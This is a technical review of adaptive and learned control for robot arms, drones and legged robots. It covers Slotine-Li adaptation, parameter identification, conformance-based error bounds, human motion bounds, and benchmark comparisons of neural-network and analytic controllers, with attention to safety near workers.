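The controller never computes V, which contains the true M and θ. It only has to exist. Substituting the control law into the equation of motion gives

M·(rate of change of s) = −(K + C)·s + Y·θ̃

Now differentiate V. The energy term contributes −sᵀ·K·s and sᵀ·Y·θ̃, together with ½·sᵀ·(rate of change of M − 2C)·s. This last expression is always zero, because of how C and M are related in the equations of mechanics. The parameter penalty contributes θ̃ᵀ·P⁻¹ times the rate of change of θ̂, which the update law makes equal to −θ̃ᵀ·Yᵀ·s. That cancels sᵀ·Y·θ̃ exactly, and leaves

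rate of change of V = −sᵀ·K·s

Slotine and Li chose the update law so that the terms containing the unknown parameters cancel. The proof therefore works even when the payload is unknown.

V can never rise, so s and the parameter errors stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the total of sᵀ·K·s over all time is at most the starting value of V. Because this total is finite and s can't change abruptly, s must approach zero, and so must the tracking error. The theorem assumes rigid links, constant parameters, a smooth and bounded desired path, and motors that deliver whatever torque the controller commands. The parameter estimates don't have to be physically consistent, because V uses the true inertia matrix. In an early test on a fast two-joint robot, Slotine and Li could estimate the initially unknown parameters within the first half second of a typical run.

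### When the learned parameters are correct

The rate of change of V depends only on s, so once the tracking error is gone, adaptation can stop while the parameter estimates are still wrong. For the joint that holds its payload still, the estimate of h settles at 1.5, but the estimate of I has almost no effect on the torque and stays near its starting guess.

An error in I also causes an error in the contact limits. If the arm's own mass is ignored, a 3 kg load at 0.5 m has a reflected mass of 3 kg at a forearm the same distance away. A 2 kg load at 0.75 m needs the same holding torque, but its reflected mass at that forearm is 1.125/0.5², or 4.5 kg. For brief contact with a trapped forearm, the ISO formula gives a speed limit of 0.92 m/s for the first load and 0.75 m/s for the second. A controller that mistakes the second load for the first can therefore hold the box perfectly while its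 estimates imply a speed limit 23% too high.

Persistent excitation rules this out. It requires a window length T and a positive number α such that the average of Yᵀ·Y over every window of length T is at least α in every direction of the parameter space. Wensing and Slotine cite the theorem that the parameter errors then go to zero. In the one-joint example, Y has the two entries a and 9.81·cos(q). If the arm swings gently around level with a peak acceleration of 2 rad/s², the averages of their squares are about 2 and 96, so α is about 2. If the arm holds still, the average square of a is zero, and no positive α exists.

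*Persistency of excitation for uniform convergence in nonlinear control systems* strengthens the result for this controller. All errors, including parameter errors, converge at a rate independent of the starting time if and only if the desired motion is persistently exciting. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) notes that nonlinear systems have no simple test for this condition, and that engineers typically use movements with many frequencies. An arm handling a box beside a worker has little opportunity to make such movements just to meet the condition.

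Wensing and Slotine proved that robots holding copies of the same object can pool their parameter updates. Their combined motions must be exciting, meaning varied enough to identify the parameters, but no single robot's motion has to be. For example, one arm could hold its copy still while another swings its own. They illustrated this in simple simulations.

A different approach retains information from past motion. Cervantes-Pérez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Three High Performance Global Tracking Composite Adaptive Controllers*, note that holding the arm in a fixed position does not satisfy persistent excitation. Their controllers need only interval excitation, meaning that the motion has to be informative only once, over some initial period. They learn from the energy balance as well as from the tracking error. For example, lifting 3 kg by 0.2 m takes 5.9 joules, and the robot can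 calculate the work its motors did from torque and velocity, without measuring acceleration. The team proved that tracking and parameter errors converge exponentially for two of the three controllers, one of which is a modified Slotine-Li controller. They tested the designs on an arm with two joints. The proofs still assume constant parameters, so information gathered with one box is not reliable for the next.

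Other recent designs do not require the learned parameters to be correct. *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) gives conditions under which the error in the estimated state goes to zero while the parameter errors only stay bounded. Its model has 65 parameters, while the physical model has 10, so the learned values need not correspond to any real load.

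### Convergence speed, overshoot and people

The literature is inconsistent about how fast the original controller converges. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) credits it with asymptotic tracking in the introduction but later calls it "exponentially convergent". Asymptotic tracking means only that the error approaches zero over time, whereas exponential convergence means that it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per second, which would let an engineer calculate when the hand will be within 1 cm of its path. The standard proof establishes only asymptotic tracking, because V includes the parameter errors but its rate of change doesn't, so V can stop falling while it is still large. Exponential convergence requires persistent excitation and some further conditions, or a modified controller such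 as those of Cervantes-Pérez and colleagues.

The theorem also does not bound how far the hand may stray before it settles. An engineer can derive a bound, but only by assuming a limit on the initial parameter errors. Suppose the joint starts exactly on its path, the mass estimate is wrong by at most 1 kg, and P is 5. Then V starts at no more than ½ × 1²/5 = 0.1. Since ½ × 0.75 × s² cannot exceed 0.1, s stays below 0.52 rad/s, e stays below 0.52/5 = 0.10 rad, and the payload stays within 5.2 cm of its path. If the mass estimate could be wrong by 2 kg, the 5.2 cm bound doubles. The guarantee therefore depends on having a correct and narrow interval for the mass, and finding such intervals is a separate problem.

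V has no term for people, so if the desired path runs through the worker, the controller will follow it. After contact it can push harder, because the update law attributes every tracking error to wrong parameters. Suppose the arm is lifting its payload and traps a forearm against a shelf, 1 cm short of the target. The error is −0.02 rad, so s is −0.1, and the mass estimate grows by 5 × 4.905 × 0.1, or about 2.5 kg per second. The arm pushes up with 24 newtons more each second, as if the box were getting heavier. After about 6.5 seconds the force passes 160 newtons, ISO's limit for sustained contact with a forearm. A torque limit, a cap on the mass estimate or a contact detector would prevent this, but the controller in the theorem includes none of them.

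### Natural adaptation laws

The ordinary update law can also drive a parameter estimate below zero, which describes a physically impossible body. Engineers have traditionally prevented this by setting upper and lower limits on each parameter. In *Decentralized Nonlinear Control of Redundant Upper Limb Exoskeleton with Natural Adaptation Law*, Hejrati and Mattila (2022) report that one widely used modular design needs 13 adaptation gains and 26 limits per rigid body. For seven bodies, that is 91 gains and 182 limits.

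The natural adaptation law replaces them all with a single gain, γ. It changes the penalty in V from a squared error to a different measure of distance between pseudo-inertia matrices. With one unknown mass m, this penalty is

γ·(ln(m̂/m) + m/m̂ − 1)

It is zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise. Differentiating it and demanding the same cancellation as before gives

rate of change of m̂ = −m̂²·Y·s/γ

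As the estimate approaches zero, the factor m̂² slows its change and the penalty grows without limit, so the estimate can never reach zero. With a true mass of 3 kg and γ = 1, the penalty is 0.1 for an estimate of 2 kg and 25.6 for one of 0.1 kg. The full version works the same way for the 4×4 matrix, so a positive definite starting estimate stays positive definite and every estimate describes a physically possible body. *Adaptive Modular Geometric Control of Robotic Manipulators* (2026) uses such a law with one gain for an entire arm.

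The law gives much weaker protection against estimates that are too high. For an estimate of 30 kg, ten times the true value, the penalty is only 1.4. The factor m̂² also speeds up growth when the estimate is already large. In the trapped-forearm example with γ = 1.8, the estimate again starts growing at 2.5 kg per second, but the force passes 160 newtons after about one second instead of 6.5. Removing the parameter limits makes the controller easier to tune, but near people an upper limit on the payload estimate is worth keeping.

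A robot that can measure contact force can avoid this problem. *Desired Impedance Allocation for Robotic Systems* (Hejrati and Mattila, 2025) combines the natural adaptation law with impedance control, which makes an arm yield to a push as if it were a chosen mass on a spring and damper. The measured force enters the reference motion, so an arm that yields as designed has no sliding error to make the estimates grow. On a seven-joint exoskeleton, including the chosen mass kept the device stable against surfaces up to 70% stiffer than a spring and damper alone allowed, a gain that came from the impedance design rather than the adaptation.

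Barjini, Bahari and colleagues (2026), in *All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulator*, applied the natural law to a machine of the kind used in construction and forestry, with electric actuators instead of hydraulic ones. They proved asymptotic stability and supplemented the physical equations with a neural network, trained on measured actuator data, to account for losses that the equations leave out. In simulations of the six-joint machine, the tool stayed within a centimetre of its path. The hardware test covered one joint under an emulated load, so the accuracy of the complete machine has been shown only in simulation.

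### Friction, flexible joints and backlash

The cancellation in the Slotine-Li proof requires the real torque to equal Y·θ for some constant θ. Constant friction and friction proportional to speed meet this condition. Cirrincione and Fagiolini list effects that do not fit it well, including friction that depends on past motion, joints that stick and then slip, elastic joints, and backlash. They write that engineers must handle these effects by either using many more parameters or adding corrective terms that reduce performance.

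If up to 1 newton-metre of friction lies outside the model, the rate of change of V for the one-joint arm is at most −20·s² + |s|. This bound is negative only while |s| exceeds 0.05 rad/s, which corresponds to a position error of about 5 mm at the payload. Below that level V can rise, and the parameter estimates can drift without any visible tracking error. The proof no longer shows even that the estimates stay bounded. Cervantes-Pérez and colleagues note that sensor noise can cause similar drift in the original controller, because Y contains signals computed from measurements.

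Leaving known parameters out of the update also has a drawback. *Adaptive Control based Friction Estimation for Tracking Control of Robot Manipulators* (2024), which uses Slotine and Li's laws to learn friction, restates that a controller that updates only some of the parameters needs an extra torque to guarantee tracking. This torque has a fixed size and always opposes s.

Flexible joints violate a different assumption, that the torque in the control law acts directly on the link. In a flexible joint, the motor turns one end of a spring and the link is attached to the other. If the joint's stiffness is 10,000 newton-metres per radian, the 3 kg payload twists it by only 0.0015 rad, which moves the payload by less than a millimetre. But the payload can also vibrate on this spring about 18 times a second. The rigid model omits this vibration, and a controller with high gains may amplify it.

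Proofs for flexible arms either cover only part of the motion or need an extra condition to guarantee that the errors reach zero. The convergence theorem in *Control of a Lightweight Flexible Robotic Arm Using Sliding Modes* applies to the slow, rigid part of the motion. *Modular Lie Algebraic PDE Control of Multibody Flexible Manipulators* (2026) models the bending of the links explicitly. Its adaptive controller keeps the errors within a band, which shrinks to zero only as the parameters converge under persistent excitation.

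Backlash is a small gap between gear teeth. While the teeth cross it, the motor turns freely and transmits no torque to the link, so no constant θ describes the joint both when the teeth touch and when they don't. Gravity normally presses the teeth together on one side. They separate when the load on the joint reverses, for example as the payload swings past the vertical, and meet again with a knock that the rigid equations do not predict.

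## Bounding the error left in a learned model

Fitted equations do not capture an arm's motion exactly, partly because of flexible joints, backlash and friction that depends on past motion. A neural model of the arm has errors too. Least squares keeps the error small on average over the recorded data, but it does not limit the error in the next movement. A safety proof that uses the best-fit values therefore applies only to an arm that matches them exactly. To cover the real arm, engineers need a set of possible behaviours that is certain to include the arm's own, and a proof that holds for the whole set.

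### An interval for the payload

In the earlier example, a joint held a payload level, 0.5 m from its axis, and a torque reading of 14.7 newton-metres gave a best fit of 3.0 kg. If engineers know that friction, sensor noise and everything else missing from the model add up to at most 1 newton-metre, the estimate is off by at most 0.2 kg, so the payload's mass is 3.0 ± 0.2 kg. This method, called set-membership estimation, keeps every parameter value that fits all the readings, given the error bound, and discards the rest.

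More readings can shrink the interval. A second reading of 15.2 newton-metres allows 2.9 to 3.3 kg, so only masses from 2.9 to 3.2 kg fit both readings. The interval shrinks most when the errors lie at opposite extremes. If the joint has exactly 1 newton-metre of friction, the readings are 15.7 newton-metres on the way up and 13.7 on the way down. The upward reading rules out masses below 3.0 kg and the downward reading rules out masses above it, leaving only 3.0 kg. Repeating the upward movement alone would not achieve this, because the error would be the same every time.

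Now let a joint with a vertical axis swing the payload in a horizontal plane at 2 rad/s, again at 0.5 m, and then brake with 20 newton-metres. The stopping angle is

I·v²/(2 × braking torque)

For the best fit of 3.0 kg, the moment of inertia I is 0.75 kg·m² and the stopping angle is 0.075 rad. For 3.2 kg the angle is 0.080 rad, so covering every possible mass adds only 2.5 mm to the payload's movement. The increase is larger if the payload's distance is also unknown and could be as much as 0.75 m. Holding still limits only mass times distance, here to 1.6 kg·m, so I could be as large as 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2 kg·m² and the stopping angle could be 0.12 rad.

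In *Provably-Safe, Online System Identification*, Zhang, Zhou and Vasudevan (2025) computed such intervals for all ten inertial parameters of the hand and payload of a real seven-joint arm. The robot starts with a wide interval for each parameter. It plans a movement that will yield information about the parameters while staying within the torque limits and avoiding obstacles for every payload the intervals allow. The measurements narrow the intervals, so the next movement can be less cautious, and the cycle repeats. To avoid measuring acceleration, the method compares the arm's momentum at two instants and relates the change to the torques in between.

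In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the arm picked up five dumbbells of unknown weight, some close to its design limit. It had to carry them around obstacles, put the lightest on a platform and stack the others in order of weight. Only their method completed the task. Methods without guaranteed intervals exceeded torque limits, hit obstacles or misplaced dumbbells. The guarantee assumes a known bound on sensor noise, known intervals for the rest of the arm's parameters, and obstacles that don't move, so it would not cover a worker at the bench.

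### Robust adaptive predictive control

A predictive controller plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first, and plans again. The robust version surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains the arm's motion for every parameter value still possible, and it keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. The adaptive version also updates the set of possible values from recent measurements. As *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) explains, a smaller set gives a narrower tube and a less cautious controller. In the braking example, the tube must extend to 0.12 rad while the payload's distance is unknown, but only to 0.080 rad once it is known.

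For parameters that change over time, *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025), which concerns stuck parts on satellites, also predicts how the bounds will change over the planning period. An arm that pours from a container would need the same prediction, since its payload gets lighter as it pours.

In simulations, robot arms controlled without such a tube failed to reach their goals. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020), a planner for a three-link arm with uncertain masses allowed for outside disturbances but not for the uncertain masses. It missed its goal and violated its constraints. In *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025), a predictive controller for a six-joint arm ignored model error and failed to reach its goal because it could no longer find a plan that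 met its constraints. The robust controllers in that comparison had 40 milliseconds for each plan. Their bounds on the model error came from sampled states, so a larger error between the samples would invalidate the guarantee.

All these methods depend on the assumed error bound. If the error at the joint can reach 1.5 newton-metres instead of 1, a 3.3 kg payload, which lies outside the "guaranteed" interval, can produce the 14.7 newton-metre reading. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that such bounds are rarely easy to justify in advance. A loose bound enlarges the parameter set, while a tight one may leave no values that fit the data. An empty set alerts the engineers to a problem, but underestimating a constant error never produces an empty set.

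Liu (2024) objects in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* that set-membership methods treat parameters as constants, whereas a safety analysis has to allow for parameters that vary. This matters for friction, which changes as a joint warms up, but little for the mass of a solid box.

### Enlarging a model until it covers the measurements

Reachset conformance derives the size of the error from measurements instead of assuming it. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable sets contain everything the real system can do, so if those sets never touch an unsafe region, neither does the robot. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks reachset conformance as the weakest of three relations between a model and a real system, but Liu explains that it is sufficient for safety properties.

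Suppose the model predicts a stopping angle of 0.075 rad and three braking tests give 0.073, 0.078 and 0.082 rad. An engineer adds an unknown disturbance torque to the model and raises the limit on its size until the predicted range includes all three results. The moving payload has 1.5 joules of kinetic energy, so stopping it in the predicted 0.075 rad takes 1.5/0.075, or 20 newton-metres, while stopping it in 0.082 rad takes 18.3. A disturbance of up to 1.7 newton-metres in either direction therefore covers all three tests. For linear models, an optimiser can efficiently find the smallest disturbances that are sufficient.

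Liu applied this to a six-joint arm. In each of 152 test suites, the robot started from the same position 15 times and repeated the same motor torques for up to five seconds without feedback. The paths diverged, and joint temperature was one of the main reasons. To cover the measured positions, the model of the third joint needed a disturbance between −1.8 and 1.6 newton-metres. Covering the velocities too widened the range to between −6.9 and 2.6 newton-metres.

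A model that represents the physics more accurately needs a smaller disturbance to cover its remaining error. Liu compared models of the same kind of arm and found that including a delay of one time step in each direction between controller and robot made the reachable sets 8 to 15 times smaller, depending on the joint. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extends the approach to robots that make and break contact. Its models also include uncertainty about the switch between contact and no contact. Tang and Althoff tested them on two three-joint robots.

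To model collisions with people, Liu treated the robot and a human hand as masses connected by springs and dampers. The data came from 43 impacts on Liu's own hand while it was free and 41 while it was clamped against a table. To contain every measured force, the free-hand model needed an uncertainty of about 80 newtons in each direction, more than a third of the 220-newton impact limit later set for the robot. In the demonstration, the robot slowed down whenever the predicted force approached the limit, and no measured force exceeded the predicted maximum. But tests on one person's hand can't establish a bound for other people, and Liu calls for tests on more varied human tissue.

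### Behaviour that nobody has measured

Liu states plainly that conformance tests are not a formal proof of conformance. They increase confidence in an assumption on which the proof depends. Lützow and colleagues put a number on this confidence. If engineers calibrate p parameters on n test cases, the expected probability that a new case stays inside the reachable sets is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

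They tested the approach on a car brake, using six test runs under different temperatures and surface conditions to set six uncertainty bounds. Both held-out runs fell inside the resulting sets, but the formula guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Reaching 99% with six parameters would take about 600 runs. They acknowledge that useful guarantees need far more data than they collected.

The formula also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning roughly that it could equally well have been any of them. When Lützow and colleagues doubled a gain in the brake's controller, the pressure rose faster and the old model failed to cover part of the curve between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. One new run was enough to update the model, and two of its six bounds grew, from 1.30 to 1.71 and from 0.27 to 0.73. The team writes that no statistical guarantee is possible until there are measurements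 from the changed system. Until then, engineers can only enlarge the sets by judgement. The same limit applies to a robot arm with a new gripper or a new program.

Liu suggests that the robot should keep comparing measurements with the reachable set and take a fail-safe action when a measurement falls outside it. This limits the consequences of a bad model, but the robot detects the error only after the model has failed.

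Lützow and colleagues proved that conformant models remain conformant when connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, so engineers don't have to repeat every test for every combination of parts. Liu's collision model is valid only for the robot controller used in the tests because it combines the uncertainty of the robot and the hand. Engineers could instead build separate conformant models of the robot and the hand and recombine them for a new controller, but the reachable sets would be larger.

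### Gaussian processes and the smoothness assumption

A Gaussian process predicts the value of an unknown function from nearby measurements and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. Engineers can use one to learn the torque that the equations of motion leave out.

Suppose this missing torque measures 0.6 newton-metres at a joint speed of 1 rad/s, with a noise of 0.1. Before measuring, the engineer assumed that the missing torque has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre, and that its values at two speeds v and v′ have the correlation

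exp(−(v − v′)²/(2ℓ²))

The length ℓ expresses how slowly the function is assumed to vary. With ℓ = 0.5 rad/s, a band of two standard deviations is 0.59 ± 0.20 newton-metres at the measured speed and 0.08 ± 1.98 at a speed of 2 rad/s, where the measurement has almost no influence. With ℓ = 2 rad/s, the band at a speed of 2 rad/s is 0.52 ± 0.96. It is about half as wide because the engineer assumed a smoother function, although no data were added.

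A proof needs a band that contains the true function. The usual assumption is that this function belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that can be built from the chosen correlation curve. Each function in the space has a norm, a number that grows as the function gets larger or rougher. If the norm is at most B and the sensor has no noise, the prediction error is at most B standard deviations. With noise, the multiplier is larger and the band holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%. No finite set of measurements can prove that the norm is at most B, because the function could be rough between the measured points.

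Ordinary friction violates the assumption because constant friction jumps from −1 to +1 newton-metre as a joint reverses, while every function in the space for this correlation is smooth. Engineers can put the jump into the equations and let the Gaussian process learn the remainder, but they must then argue that the remainder is smooth.

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption, that the true system lies in such a space, and proves that a robot can then explore safely without a prior model or a backup controller. Engineers therefore do not need accurate equations, but they still have to justify the smoothness assumption for their machine.

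### Lipschitz bounds on neural models

An ordinary neural model has no error band. One way to add one uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Suppose a network predicts the arm's acceleration to within 0.1 rad/s² at every tested point. At a distance δ from the nearest test, both the network's output and the real acceleration may have changed, so the error is at most

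0.1 + (L_network + L_arm)·δ

Such bounds tend to be loose. The simplest estimate of L_network multiplies the largest amplification of each layer. For example, suppose a network has two units that each double the input and replace negative results with zero, and a final layer that subtracts one unit from the other. The output is always zero, so the true constant is zero. But the first layer can amplify by 2.83 and the second by 1.41, so the estimate is 4. It is too high because it combines worst cases that no single input can cause together, and the excess multiplies with each layer. Even an exact constant applies the network's steepest slope everywhere, including where the network is flatter.

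Reducing δ is also hard, because the arm at the bench has 14 state variables and seven torques, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10²¹ points. L_arm is unknown, and the jump in friction makes it infinite at zero speed.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, show how a loose constant leads to a cautious controller. They check sampled states near the edge of the safe set and prove that a safe command exists for all states there if one exists at every sample with a margin of

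k·(1 + L·Δt)·δ

where k is the Lipschitz constant of the function that measures safety, L that of the network and Δt the time step. With k = 1, Δt = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.012 for L = 10 and 0.21 for L = 1,000. If safety is a distance in metres, the robot must keep an extra 21 cm instead of 1.2 cm. Computing a command took 0.36 seconds for a network with 100 units, or 18 time steps of this length. The proof treats the network as the true dynamics, so the gap between network and robot remains open.

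Conformance can bound a model's error without Lipschitz constants. Lützow and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict brake pressure, then added uncertainty to the network's internal offsets and output. They enlarged this uncertainty until the predicted sets contained every measured pressure. These sets were wider than those of the physics-based model.

### Bounding how a person moves

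A model of the worker, like a model of the arm, must predict a set that contains what really happens. A model with a fixed speed bound assumes only that nobody moves faster than, say, 2 m/s. After one second, a pedestrian could then be anywhere within 2 m of their current position, or within 2.1 m of their measured position if the tracking error is 0.1 m.

The motion model of Liu and co-workers also uses the pedestrian's current velocity and limits acceleration to 0.6 m/s². Under this model, someone walking at 1.2 m/s will be within 0.3 m of the point 1.2 m ahead after one second. Tracking errors of 0.1 m in position and 0.1 m/s in velocity raise this radius to 0.5 m. The robot then has to avoid a circle with about one eighteenth of the area that the fixed bound requires.

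The researchers tested the model on video of 420 pedestrians in a Zurich street. The model's bounds contained the real movement in 19,843 of 20,084 cases, or 98.8%. In 229 of the 241 failures, the pedestrian moved faster than 2 m/s, which would also break a fixed bound of 2 m/s. Only 12 failures came from abrupt changes of direction, so the acceleration limit added very few failures. However, the researchers had chosen that limit using the same video. They recommend the model for closed settings such as production plants, where an operator can require people to walk and avoid sudden turns.

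In simulated dense crowds, a mobile robot using this model averaged 0.92 m/s when it moved with the flow, compared with 0.27 m/s for one using a fixed safety zone. Against the flow, the speeds were 0.15 and 0.10 m/s. Neither robot hit anyone while moving, though the simulated pedestrians also tried to avoid the robot.

The walking model doesn't suit the bench, where the worker's hands are closest to the arm. In the 0.3 seconds the arm needed to stop in the earlier example, an acceleration of 0.6 m/s² would move a resting hand only 2.7 cm, and real hands are much faster. For the collision experiments, Liu and Althoff considered a hand's future velocity unpredictable and returned to a fixed bound of 2 m/s, which allows 60 cm of movement in the same time.

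A neural predictor can learn habits that neither model includes, such as a worker reaching for the next part after a tool clicks. Its forecast may be much narrower, but ordinary training doesn't limit how far a person can depart from it. Engineers could use recorded movements to calibrate a safety radius around the forecast. Liu cites an argument that robots near people need a failure probability below 10⁻⁸, and that existing learning methods can't compute accurate confidence bounds at that level. Calibrating even a single radius to that level would take about 100 million exchangeable recordings, according to the coverage formula of Lützow and colleagues. People also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot, which makes old recordings a poor guide to new situations.

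Engineers can let a neural predictor choose the arm's path if a fixed bound on the worker's speed determines when the arm must stop. A wrong forecast causes unnecessary stops, but the safety proof holds as long as the worker stays within that bound.

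## How neural-network controllers adapt and how they perform against analytic ones

A new neural network has random weights, so it produces useless commands. Engineers can train it to copy examples of good control, or let it try commands in a simulator and reward it for good results. Many projects do both.

### Learning by imitation

A person can provide the training examples by guiding the robot by hand. Cardona and colleagues describe a humanoid that learned to lift objects this way, and note that demonstrations can convey timing and force as well as the path. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its command in each recorded state is close to the recorded command.

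A network can also be trained to imitate an analytic controller. Nurbayeva and Rubagotti (2024), in *Safely Imitating Predictive Control Policies for Real-Time Human-Aware Manipulator Motion Planning*, trained networks to copy a predictive controller for a UR5, a six-joint industrial arm. The controller replans every 50 milliseconds and follows speed and separation monitoring for a person moving at up to 2 m/s. The network's 48 inputs are the six joint angles and the coordinates of 14 points on the person's upper body. It outputs six joint speeds, and training minimises the squared differences between these and the predictive controller's.

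Recordings of a teacher contain only the states that the teacher reaches. Suppose a teacher multiplies the position error by 0.8 at each step, and its recordings contain no errors above 4 cm. A network copies the teacher but adds a mistake of up to 1 cm per step. If the network had learned the right correction everywhere, an error starting from zero could never exceed 5 cm. In the worst case, though, the error passes 4 cm on the eighth step, where the network has no examples. If the network stops correcting there, the error can grow by another centimetre per step.

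Dataset aggregation addresses this problem. The network drives the simulated robot, the teacher computes the action it would have taken in each state the network reached, and these actions join the training data. Nurbayeva and Rubagotti used the teacher's own motions for the first 30 of 2,000 training rounds and the network's motions after that. With the same network design, training only on the teacher's motions gave an 18.5% higher error on validation data. The method suits an analytic teacher because, unlike a human demonstrator, it can compute actions for a million states.

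### Learning in a simulator with varied physics

Reinforcement learning trains a network using a reward instead of a teacher. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, trained a network this way to fly a drone along a moving path. The reward rises as the drone gets closer to the path and falls with errors in heading and speed. The training algorithm tries random variations of the commands and makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. Training for 200 million steps took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, with 4,096 simulated drones flying in parallel.

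The approach became common in walking robots after 2019. *CTBC* (2025), a paper on climbing robots, describes how Hwangbo and colleagues trained a walking policy in 2019, along with a separate network that modelled the motors. A later group needed only 20 minutes of simulated training to produce a policy that worked on a real robot without further adjustment.

A simulator never matches the real robot exactly, so engineers often give each simulated robot slightly different physics, a technique called domain randomization. Kunapuli and colleagues varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust, then tested on 1,000 drones drawn from the 20% range. The network's typical position error was 12.4 cm when trained without variation, 11.9 cm with 20% variation and 11.3 cm with 40%. For an analytic controller tuned on the same simulated drones, the errors were 16.3, 16.1 and 21.6 cm. It had only eight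 gains to adjust, too few to suit such a wide range of drones.

Varying a simulator's parameters doesn't help with effects the simulator leaves out. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies trained without a model of the backlash in a small humanoid's leg mechanism were brittle on the real robot.

### Adapting while the weights stay fixed

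Most trained controllers keep their weights fixed during use. They can still adapt to a new payload if their input includes recent history, because their internal signals then change with the payload. In the one-joint example, the torque needed to hold the payload level depends on its mass. A network that receives recent torques and angles can learn this relation during training and apply it to each new payload.

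A common way to train such a network starts with a teacher network that receives the payload's mass, the friction and other hidden quantities directly from the simulator. A student network then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from sensor history alone. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) tested controllers on a six-legged robot, including RMA (rapid motor adaptation), a well-known version of this method.

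The Slotine-Li controller instead updates a stored estimate of the mass, and its proof covers any constant payload. A network responds reliably only to payloads like those in training, and it stops accounting for the box once the informative readings leave its history window. An engineer also can't simply cap the network's payload estimate, because the network may have no single signal that represents the mass.

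Neither design can extract information that the motion doesn't contain. While the arm holds still, neither can distinguish the two loads from the earlier example, which need the same torque but have moments of inertia of 0.75 and 1.125 kg·m². If a student network learns to estimate the inertia by minimising squared error, and both loads are equally common in training, its best estimate is the average, 0.94 kg·m², which is wrong for both.

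Some controllers keep learning while in use. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) updates a model of the disturbances acting on a walking robot, and a predictive controller uses the updated model to compute its commands.

### Drones: how much depends on a fair comparison

Published comparisons often favour the network. Kunapuli and colleagues found three recurring biases in drone research. Some researchers trained the network on the measured objective but tuned the analytic controller by hand. Some tuned the analytic controller while the drone hovered and then tested it on fast paths. Others gave only the network a preview of the path ahead.

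Giving only one controller a preview can distort a comparison. In tests on a drone with a rigid arm, the network had a typical position error of 11.8 cm with a preview. The analytic controller's error was 31.8 cm without a preview and 13.6 cm with one. If only the network had received a preview, it would have seemed almost three times as accurate as the analytic controller.

The analytic design here was a geometric controller, which computes thrust and turning forces from a formula derived from the drone's equations of motion. Unlike a predictive controller, it doesn't optimise a plan. With equal access to the objective, the data and the preview, the two designs performed as follows over 1,000 simulated flights, or 100 trials for ball catching:

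| Test | Network | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, plain drone | 11.9 cm | 15.8 cm |
| Position error, drone with arm | 11.8 cm | 13.6 cm |
| Balls caught, 0.79 s available | 65% | 30% |
| Balls caught, 1.53 s available | 100% | 49% |
| Balls caught, 1.99 s available | 99% | 97% |

The network recovers faster from a large error, which explains its success with balls, but it settles slightly off the target, while the geometric controller's error goes to zero. The geometric controller earned a higher reward on the drone with an arm (13.8 against 13.6 out of 15), but the network earned more on the plain drone (14.2 against 13.4), contrary to the paper's conclusion that the geometric controller scores better. All the flights were simulated.

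### Legged robots: predictive control as rival and trainer

A predictive controller's model can limit its performance. *RL + Model-based Control* (2023) compared a predictive controller with a learned policy on a simulated walking robot crossing random steps up to 15 cm high, with 20 trials per setting. The predictive controller struggled because it planned with a simplified model poorly suited to uneven ground. The learned policy coped with the terrain, even though it started from reference motions generated by the same model.

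More recent tests push the robot instead of changing the ground. The hexapod study compared learned policies with a predictive controller by disturbing a simulated robot once a second and recording the largest change in velocity that each controller withstood. The robot was most vulnerable to sideways pushes. The small humanoid with backlash in its legs took about five seconds to steady itself after a forward push of 0.38 m/s. Its learned policy issued commands 50 times a second, compared with 500 for the baseline predictive controller.

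Other researchers use predictive control to train the network. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) computes a predictive plan ten times per simulated second and rewards the policy for following it. The resulting policies recovered from pushes better than policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in every direction tested. The team also tried one on a real humanoid, which they pushed and loaded with extra weight. This is good evidence that an analytic model helps a network learn, but it doesn't show whether neural-network or analytic controllers are better.

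### A faster arm that broke the speed limit

The UR5 experiments measured both task time and a safety rule. The real arm moved between two positions while a computer replayed recorded movements of a person who had not appeared in the training data. Nobody stood beside the arm. Nurbayeva (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Imitation Learning Algorithms for Robot Motion Planning*, the thesis behind the article, gives averages over 50 experiments. The last column comes from a separate test in which the replayed person worked much closer to the arm:

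| Controller | Task time | Average computation | Longest computation | Time above the speed limit, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller | 18.9 s | 43.8 ms | 119 ms | 0% |
| Best network | 15.3 s | 1.4 ms | 29.4 ms | 41% |
| Same design with safety filter | 16.0 s | 1.1 ms | 32.4 ms | 0% |

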